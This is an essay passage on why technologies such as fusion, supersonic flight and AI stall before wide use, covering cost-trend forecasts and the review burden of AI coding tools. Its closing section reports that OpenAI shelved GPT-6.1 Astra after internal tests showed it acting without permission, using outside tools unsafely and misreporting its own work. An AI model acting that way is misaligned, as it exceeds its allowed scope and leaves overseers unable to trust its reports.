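From 1969 to 1995, the record rose about 40,000-fold, doubling every 20 months. That is faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. But no tokamak in the data has beaten the 1995 record. The planned value for ITER, an international project, is a little over nine times that record. On the old trend, a machine would have reached that value in about 2000.

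The triple product is an imperfect measure. Wurzel and Hsu warn that researchers can make up for low density with longer confinement, but that temperature doesn't trade off in the same way. TFTR set its record with an exceptionally hot plasma, about 500 million degrees. In 1997, JET came closer to producing as much energy as it took in, without setting a triple-product record. JET's later experiments weren't attempts at a record. Even so, no tokamak has beaten JET's 1997 energy ratio of about 0.67, so progress has stalled by that measure too.

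In 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. Researchers now joke that fusion power is 30 years away and always will be (The NESS, *Where's My Self-Driving Car?*, 2021).

The trend stopped largely because the next machine had to be much bigger and more expensive. In 1976, American officials published a plan in which the date of a demonstration fusion plant depended on the budget. They thought that with the lowest level of funding, a practical plant might never be built. Congress cut fusion spending in the 1990s, and TFTR closed in 1997. The world's main effort then went into ITER, which 35 countries are building.

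Tests in 2021 revealed leaks in ITER's thermal shield, so engineers replaced about 23 kilometres of cooling pipe, as Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* reports. The first experiments are now due in 2034, about 18 years later than planned. By October 2026, six of the nine sections of the reactor chamber were in place. Operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel a power plant would use, should begin in 2039, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*.

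Laser fusion has overtaken tokamaks on the ratio of energy released to energy put in. The National Ignition Facility in California fires lasers at a tiny fuel capsule. In December 2022, the fuel released 1.5 times the energy the laser delivered, and in April 2025 it released 4.13 times. The facility is still the only machine to have passed a ratio of 1, according to Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*. But the laser uses about 300 megajoules of electricity per shot, and its best shot released under 9 megajoules.

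Shankland's employer, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, hopes to be next. Its SPARC tokamak can be much smaller than ITER because its new superconducting magnets produce stronger fields. The company has raised $4 billion, and SPARC was about 80% complete in July 2026, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. Its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, says the company is turning the impossible "into inevitable" and promises commercial fusion in the 2030s.

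*The Quest for Fusion Energy*, published in Inference, argues that practical fusion power is unlikely to arrive within half a century. The experimental reactor SPARC will soon test part of that claim. But even if SPARC produces more energy than it takes in, it won't show that a power plant can run continuously at a reasonable price. IFP, an American think tank, points out that a successful design would still have to compete on cost with other low-carbon electricity.

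### Supersonic passenger flight

Airliners became much faster in the middle of the twentieth century. The DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 200 miles an hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at nearly 600. Concorde, which entered service in 1976, flew at about 1,350. If that trend had continued, today's airliners would fly at almost 15,000 miles an hour. Instead, most fly at around 560, slightly slower than the 707.

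In the 1960s, the American aircraft industry expected airlines to buy about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Boeing put the cockpit of its 747 above the main deck so that the plane could easily become a freighter once passengers had moved to faster aircraft. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with British Airways and Air France.

Concorde worked, but it was expensive to run. It burned about four times as much fuel per seat as a 747 on an Atlantic crossing, and oil prices rose sharply just before it entered service. Its sonic boom made it unwelcome over land, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over its territory in 1973. That ruled out many of the routes that might have paid for more aircraft. A crash in 2000 killed 113 people, and the two airlines that flew Concorde retired it in 2003.

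Bostrom distinguishes between obtaining a capability and using it, and supersonic passenger flight illustrates the difference. Airlines offered it for 27 years and then stopped, although people still knew how to do it.

Some companies are trying again. The American company Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025. NASA's X-59, which is shaped to reduce the sonic boom to a quiet thump, first flew that October. President Trump has ordered regulators to replace the American ban with a noise limit. Better engineering may therefore remove the legal obstacle, but no supersonic airliner is in service yet. Flying faster than sound creates extra drag, so a supersonic plane will probably always need more fuel per passenger than an equally well-designed slower plane.

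### Speech recognition

The word error rate of speech recognition software, roughly the share of words it gets wrong, fell steadily in the 1990s and then hardly changed for most of the next decade. In 2008, Bill Gates of Microsoft expected people to make more internet searches by voice than by keyboard within five years, but in 2013 they still typed nearly all of their searches.

In May 2010, the writer Robert Fortner argued in his essay *Rest in Peas: The Unrecognized Death of Speech Recognition* that accuracy had stopped improving in 2001, well short of human level, and that more computing power and data hadn't helped. This fairly described the existing method, which used statistical models of the sounds in each word.

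The next year, Seide, Li and Yu at Microsoft replaced part of that method with a deep neural network. On a standard test of telephone conversations, the error rate fell from 23.6% to 16.1%. Microsoft reported 5.9% in 2016, about the same as the rate for professional transcribers on that test. Voice assistants and automatic captions came into wide use in the same decade.

Researchers had already tried neural networks on speech in the 1980s, with far less data and computing power. Hinton's group did much of the early work on the new approach. Hinton was too optimistic about radiology, but he had been right about speech when many people had given up on it.

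The software didn't need to be very reliable, because a person who dictates a message can see a wrong word and correct it. Cutting errors to a quarter, from 23.6% to 5.9%, was enough, though that is a gain of only 0.6 of a nine. The test was easier than everyday use. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five companies' systems on recorded interviews and found average error rates of 35% for black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

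### Solar power

A solar panel able to produce one watt in full sunlight cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money, according to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). By 2013 the price was 82 cents, after falling by about 10% a year on average since 1980.

Official forecasters repeatedly underestimated how quickly people would install solar panels. In 2009, the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, expected the world's solar capacity to grow from 23 gigawatts to 244 by 2030. Capacity passed that level in 2016. By the end of 2024 it was over 2,000 gigawatts, having doubled about every two years and four months since 2009. In its main forecasts, the agency had long assumed that the number of panels installed each year would stay fairly flat, even though that number kept growing.

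People could use solar power long before it was good enough for the electricity grid. In 1958 it powered a satellite, for which almost any price was acceptable. Later it supplied pocket calculators and remote buildings, and then homes in countries that subsidized it generously, such as Japan and Germany. Sales in each market paid for more production, which made panels cheaper for the next. A fusion plant that produces less energy than it uses has no such customers, so governments and investors have to pay for all the development until it works.

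### Five causes, and what better technology can do about them

| Cause | Main examples | Can technical progress remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical ceiling | Speech recognition before 2011 | Yes, but usually through a new method |
| Unproven safety | Watson for Oncology, gene therapy | Partly, because testing also takes time |
| Cost | Concorde, fusion | Yes, if the technology also gains on its rivals |
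| A job wider than the automated task | Radiology | Only by automating the other tasks too |
| Law | Overland supersonic flight, radiology software without a doctor | Only indirectly |

Most of these technologies stalled for more than one reason. Fusion still has technical problems, but some of the delay comes from the cost of building machines large enough to work on them. In radiology, better software would remove one obstacle, but the law, the insurers and the radiologist's other tasks would still limit its use.

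Gene therapy, which treats disease by changing a patient's genes, stalled over safety. It seemed close to success in the 1990s until a few patients suffered severe side effects and one died. The NESS estimates that this set the field back by about two decades. Researchers had to develop safer ways of delivering genes and then show in trials that they were safer. Faster research could have shortened the development much more than the trials.

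Whether a technology is cheap enough for wide use also depends on its competitors' prices. Suppose a new source of electricity costs twice as much as the existing one, and its price falls by 5% a year. It will match the old source's price in about 14 years if that price stays the same, but never if that price also falls by 5% a year. Fusion power may become much cheaper and still cost more than power from solar panels and batteries.

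A forecast of the technology alone is least useful for predicting when a law will change, because legislators can change a law without any technical progress or keep it despite a great deal. Engineers can influence legislators by removing the reason for the law, as NASA hopes to do by making sonic booms quieter.

### Why hand-picked cases say little about frequency

These cases can show why technologies stall, but not how often. Suppose 1,000 technologies looked promising in 1970. Whether 50 or 950 of them later stalled, a writer could easily find four that did and two that succeeded. Estimating the frequency requires the whole list, including technologies that failed so early that they have been forgotten.

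Which technologies count as stalled also depends on when the list is made. Speech recognition would have been on it in 2010, and fusion could leave it in the 2030s. A stall that has lasted decades is evidence of a serious obstacle, but not of a permanent one.

A better test is to choose the technologies before anyone knows how they will turn out. *MIT Technology Review* has long published lists of expected breakthroughs, and *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that these forecasts were poor. The study suggests that the magazine probably relied too much on new science, and proposes watching instead for technologies that are already improving rapidly, as electronic components have for decades. But the magazine's editors chose what seemed most exciting, so their record doesn't show how often technologies in general succeed either.

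### What dozens of cost trends show

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested forecasts on as many technologies as they could find data for. They collected the yearly cost and production of 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and aluminium, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They then picked a past date, fitted a formula to the data before it, and compared the formula's forecasts with what happened afterwards.

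They tested six formulas. The two most important were

$$\text{Moore's law: } p = B\,e^{-at} \qquad\qquad \text{Wright's law: } p = B\,x^{-w}$$

Here *p* is the cost of one unit, *t* is time, *x* is the total number of units ever made, and *B*, *a* and *w* are constants. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles.

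Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was close behind. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found that Wright's law was only slightly better. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially over time. If total production doubles every three years and cost falls by 10% a year, cost also falls by about 27% per doubling, so both laws fit.

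Moore's law and Wright's law would give different forecasts if production stopped growing. Under Moore's law, costs would keep falling over time, which is close to what people mean by "only a matter of time". Under Wright's law, further progress would depend on people continuing to build the technology in growing numbers. Nagy and colleagues had too few examples of a halt in production to choose between the two laws. Fusion isn't in their data, but its record stalled when researchers stopped building larger machines, which fits Wright's law better.

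Farmer and Lafond made a similar test with more attention to the size of the errors. They started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including nuclear electricity. For the other 53, they treated cost as a random walk with a trend:

$$\log p_t = \log p_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

The average yearly change is *μ*, and *n* is a random shock. The effects of shocks persist, so forecasts are less certain for years further ahead. *μ* is also an estimate, and any error in it adds to the forecast error each year.

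Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, each based on the previous five yearly changes in cost. The errors grew about as fast as their model predicted once they allowed a good or bad year to influence the next. Up to 11 years ahead, the forecasts showed no significant bias towards optimism or pessimism. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

Technologies that improved faster were harder to predict. By their formulas, if a cost falls by 10% a year, a ten-year forecast based on 16 years of data has roughly a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of about 1.7 of the actual cost. For a cost that falls by 40% a year, the factor is closer to nine.

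These studies are good evidence that steady trends in cost often continue, and that sudden breaks are less common than a list of famous stalls suggests. But they can't show what share of technologies stall before wide use. A product needs several years of sales or production to have a cost record, so fusion power and flying cars could not have been in the data. Farmer and Lafond also removed technologies that weren't improving, because they wanted to study those that were. Anyone using their results to estimate a new technology's chance of success would be counting mostly successes.

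The studies also measure cost rather than adoption. Nuclear electricity became more expensive in their data, yet it supplies about 9% of the world's electricity. A product can also get cheaper every year and still be too expensive for most customers.

Farmer and Lafond's work on solar power shows how much forecasts of price and adoption can differ in accuracy. Their formula gives a middle estimate of about 27 cents per watt for solar panels in 2024, with a 95% range from 6 cents to $1.30. Chinese manufacturers were selling panels for about 10 cents per watt by the end of that year, within the range. They also projected that solar power would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if production kept growing at the same rate, though they warned that they had no good way to estimate the error. In 2024, solar power supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity was about a fifth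 of the energy people used.

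## Obstacles to deployment outside the model

Suppose an AI system can decide insurance claims as well as a trained clerk. Before an insurer can use it every day, someone has to check its decisions, connect it to the company's records, settle who pays for a wrong decision and satisfy the regulator. All of this has to cost less than the clerks. A better model makes some of these tasks easier but barely affects others.

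### When checking takes too long

Take a task that takes a person 60 minutes. An AI system gets it right with probability *s*. A person spends *r* minutes reviewing the result and, after each failure, does the whole task from scratch. If the review catches every failure and running the system costs nothing, the average human time per task in minutes is

$$r + 60(1-s)$$

The AI saves time only if this is less than 60, so *r* must be less than 60*s*. At a 50% success rate, for example, the review has to take less than 30 minutes. The table shows the average human time for three lengths of review.

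| Success rate | 5-minute review | 20-minute review | 45-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53 | 68 | 93 |
| 50% | 35 | 50 | 75 |
| 80% | 17 | 32 | 57 |
| 95% | 8 | 23 | 48 |
| 100% | 5 | 20 | 45 |

If a task takes a person an hour and they must redo it whenever the system fails, a system that fails half the time saves an average of 25 minutes per task when its work takes 5 minutes to check, while one that succeeds 80% of the time saves only 3 minutes when checking takes 45. Even a perfect system's work has to be reviewed, so a 20-minute review means the person can be at most three times as fast.

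AI is easier to deploy on work that is quick to check. A programmer can run a bug fix through a set of tests in seconds, but a lawyer checking a memo may have to read every case it cites, which can take nearly as long as writing the memo. AI also tends to improve fastest on work that a program can grade, which is already quick to check.

Reviewers also miss failures. Suppose the system succeeds 90% of the time, a ten-minute review catches four failures out of five, and each missed failure takes 40 hours to fix. Redoing tasks adds about 5 minutes on average and missed failures add 48, so the total is 63 minutes, slightly more than the 60 a person takes. But people also make mistakes. If one in every hundred tasks done by hand contains a mistake that also takes 40 hours to fix, a person working alone averages 84 minutes per task, compared with about 65 for the AI and its reviewer. A company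 that assumes its employees make no mistakes will therefore reject systems that would have helped it.

Once a system is reliable enough, a company can save more time by dropping the review. If an undetected failure wastes *F* minutes, a review that catches every failure saves time only if *r* is less than (1 − *s*)(*F* − 60). When a failure wastes 40 hours, that limit is almost four hours at a 90% success rate but only a little over two minutes at 99.9%. Before dropping the review, the company would need thousands of varied tests to know that the success rate is 99.9%.

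### AI as Normal Technology

In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that obstacles like these will spread AI's economic effects over decades, even if models keep improving quickly. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect its effects to be profound but don't claim to know what they will be.

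*AI as Normal Technology* separates four stages that move at different speeds. Narayanan's slides for a talk on the paper illustrate the first three with language models (a new method), an AI code editor (a product built on it) and individuals who use it to make simple apps (early adoption). The last stage is adaptation, in which organisations and laws change to suit the technology. A company can release a new model to millions of people in a day, but people take years to change their habits, and institutions can take much longer. For example, factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their factories around many small motors.

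Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors are dangerous. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), gives the example of medicine, where malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage careless use. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023.

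Liability can keep human review in place after its benefits have stopped justifying the effort. A doctor who remains liable for a diagnosis has good reason to check every case, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than she does. Companies can't easily pass the blame to their software either. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Regulation can also hold back an entire system, however good the new technology is. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

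Narayanan and Kapoor don't think recursive self-improvement would remove these limits, because they lie outside the models. They also say their thesis shouldn't become more convincing because GPT-5 was a disappointment, or less convincing because of a breakthrough tomorrow. This is consistent, but it means only evidence about adoption can test the thesis.

Their evidence partly supports their claims. According to Narayanan's slides, 40% of American adults use generative AI, but it assists with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later that number had apparently only doubled. Almost a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

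These figures are from 2025 or earlier, and the last one also counts against the thesis. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it made ChatGPT switch to reasoning automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose sharply. People didn't need years to learn when to select a reasoning model, because ChatGPT now did it for them. A product change like this wouldn't help a hospital decide who is liable, though.

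### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over its own development, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view of adoption and was surprised that they said so little about recursive self-improvement. They replied that he had mostly talked past them, but in a footnote they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong and that recursive self-improvement would make this more likely.

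That admission matters because their historical comparisons involve technologies that people had to learn to use. Factory owners, for example, had to work out for themselves how to rearrange their buildings around electric motors. If AI adds labour itself, as Patel believes, a sufficiently capable system could learn a job much as a new employee does, and the company would have less to reorganise. The system could also write the documents a regulator wants or check another system's work, but it couldn't change the law or accept liability.

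Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* looks for the assumptions behind the slow forecast and asks whether developers can build general AI in an "ivory tower." If models need experience of real workplaces to keep improving, slow adoption would also slow technical progress. Otherwise, a laboratory could develop a far more capable system while most companies were still learning to use the old one.

Others mainly object to the word "normal". The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks the essay is probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But the LessWrong copy of the post argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is like earlier technologies. Narayanan seems to expect something like artificial general intelligence within a few decades, and the EA Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that "normal"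 is the wrong word for machines that can replace people in much of what they do.

These objections are fair, but they barely affect the forecast about speed. Someone can believe that AI will change human life more than electricity did and still expect a hospital to take twenty years to adopt it.

### Whether software escapes the fate of cars

Karpathy thinks some production software needs as much reliability as a self-driving car. In October 2025 he also called the excitement about coding agents exaggerated. But by late January 2026 he was writing about a "phase shift", according to *AI made developers slower then December happened* (2026).

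A programmer usually has a chance to catch a mistake in software before it does any harm. She can test a change, release it to 1% of users and withdraw it if something breaks, whereas a car that misreads a junction has to act at once. This advantage over cars is much smaller for code that handles payments or medical records, because a leak of customers' data cannot be undone.

Unlike self-driving cars, AI for software development is clearly in wide use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which over 70% of developers reported using AI every day. It is harder to establish how much more they get done.

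In early 2025, METR ran an experiment with sixteen experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected AI to make them faster.

METR began a larger experiment that August with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the original group now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the 47 new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero (METR, 2026).

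METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because the developers who gain most from AI tended not to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One held back any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline. Some developers ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that the true gain is likely larger than it measured.

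Developers' own estimates are much higher. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents' median estimates were a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work and a 3-fold gain in speed. They recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, when METR's first experiment was finding a slowdown. The survey and the experiment involved different people, and the experiment measured speed rather than value, but the discrepancy is a reason to discount the later estimates as well. METR's staff, who know about the gap between perceived and measured gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

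### A company that set out to double its output

He and colleagues followed a software company that had nearly ideal conditions for AI. It paid for coding tools without limits, and in June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. A merged pull request is a proposed change that has become part of a program.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Because some of that increase could have had causes other than AI, He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after adopting AI with how output changed over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 46% gain at the level of AI use in April 2026. Two stricter methods,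 which average over all the months after adoption, gave gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate the gain because it grows with practice.

The gain doesn't seem to come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But it was 44% in projects started since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, and much of the world's important software is old.

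Human reviewers couldn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. In the 60-minute example's terms, the company reduced *r* by having people check less.

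That may have been a sensible decision. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would show a sudden collapse in quality, but they can miss security holes and code that becomes harder to maintain over several years.

Other organisations haven't all reduced review in the same way. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks at public code from 224 organisations with prominent AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The median rate for AI-assisted pull requests was 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people probably account for it. Among those the study calls "fleet operators",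 the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

Review is rarer still in a wider sample of open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written with AI had no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. The share was 87% for contributors who owned none of the existing code. Many of these projects may have nobody relying on them, in which case skipping review does little harm.

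At He and colleagues' company, AI tools still cost much less than engineers. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. If an engineer costs $15,000 a month, $856 is about 6% of that, so even a 14% gain in useful output would pay for it. But AI spending per pull request had risen more than tenfold. At OpenAI, the median researcher uses $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices, which comes to about $50,000 a month, more than most engineers earn. A company spending that much needs evidence that the extra work is valuable, which a count of pull requests can't provide.

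### From code to software that people use

More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied over 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone.

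| Measure of output | With AI, compared with without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

The gain shrinks at every step towards the customer. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to people, who still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at each step is 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero they would be like left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless. If AI output *A* and human effort *H* have equal weight and both start at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 gives a final output of

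$$Y=\left(\tfrac12 A^{-3}+\tfrac12 H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Doubling *A* alone raises *Y* by 21%. Making *A* infinite raises *Y* by only 26%, because only the human part then limits output. Doubling both *A* and the human part doubles *Y*. In this model, a much better code-writing system would add little to what companies already have, while a system that took over reviewing and releasing could add a lot.

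The number of releases may understate the gain, because a release can contain more improvements than it used to. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces. Overall, new apps have become more common since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps fail to attract even a modest audience. These apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, but the data can't distinguish between the two explanations. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where improvements don't have to compete for attention.

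AI has advanced furthest in software. Because people could check their work, coding agents came into wide use while they still made frequent mistakes, whereas driverless cars had to become safe before companies could deploy them widely. The checking now limits what companies gain from coding agents.

### A capable model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026, but shelved the release in late September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better than its predecessor at long tasks with little human help, but worse at staying within the limits users set. In internal tests, it sometimes continued without asking for permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

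GPT-6.1 Astra gave less accurate accounts of what it had and hadn't done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reports its work, as quoted in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

An agent's work takes much longer to check when its reports are inaccurate. A manager who can trust an agent's summary may need five minutes to review several hours of work. If she can't, she has to inspect the files, the messages and every outside service the agent used. A model can therefore succeed more often and still save less time if *r* rises faster than 60*s*.

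The faults may be hard to separate from the improvement. OpenAI had been trying to reduce what it calls "model laziness", where a model stops before finishing a difficult task. A more persistent agent pushes through obstacles, including some that are there on purpose. Jain said finding the right balance remains difficult.

OpenAI paused the release under its own standard; no law or regulator required it to. It was already investigating several incidents with its agents. One of these had led it to pause training of its most capable models, but that incident involved a different model, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The public accounts rely on OpenAI's statements and a Wall Street Journal report, and they don't include how often the model misbehaved. Outsiders can't judge whether a competitor would have released it.

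OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the problems and to use the same base model, with more reinforcement learning, for later models in the GPT-6 series, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). If the extra training works, customers will get most of the new abilities somewhat later than planned. If persistence and staying within limits continue to conflict, OpenAI will have to make the models less persistent or leave customers with more to check.
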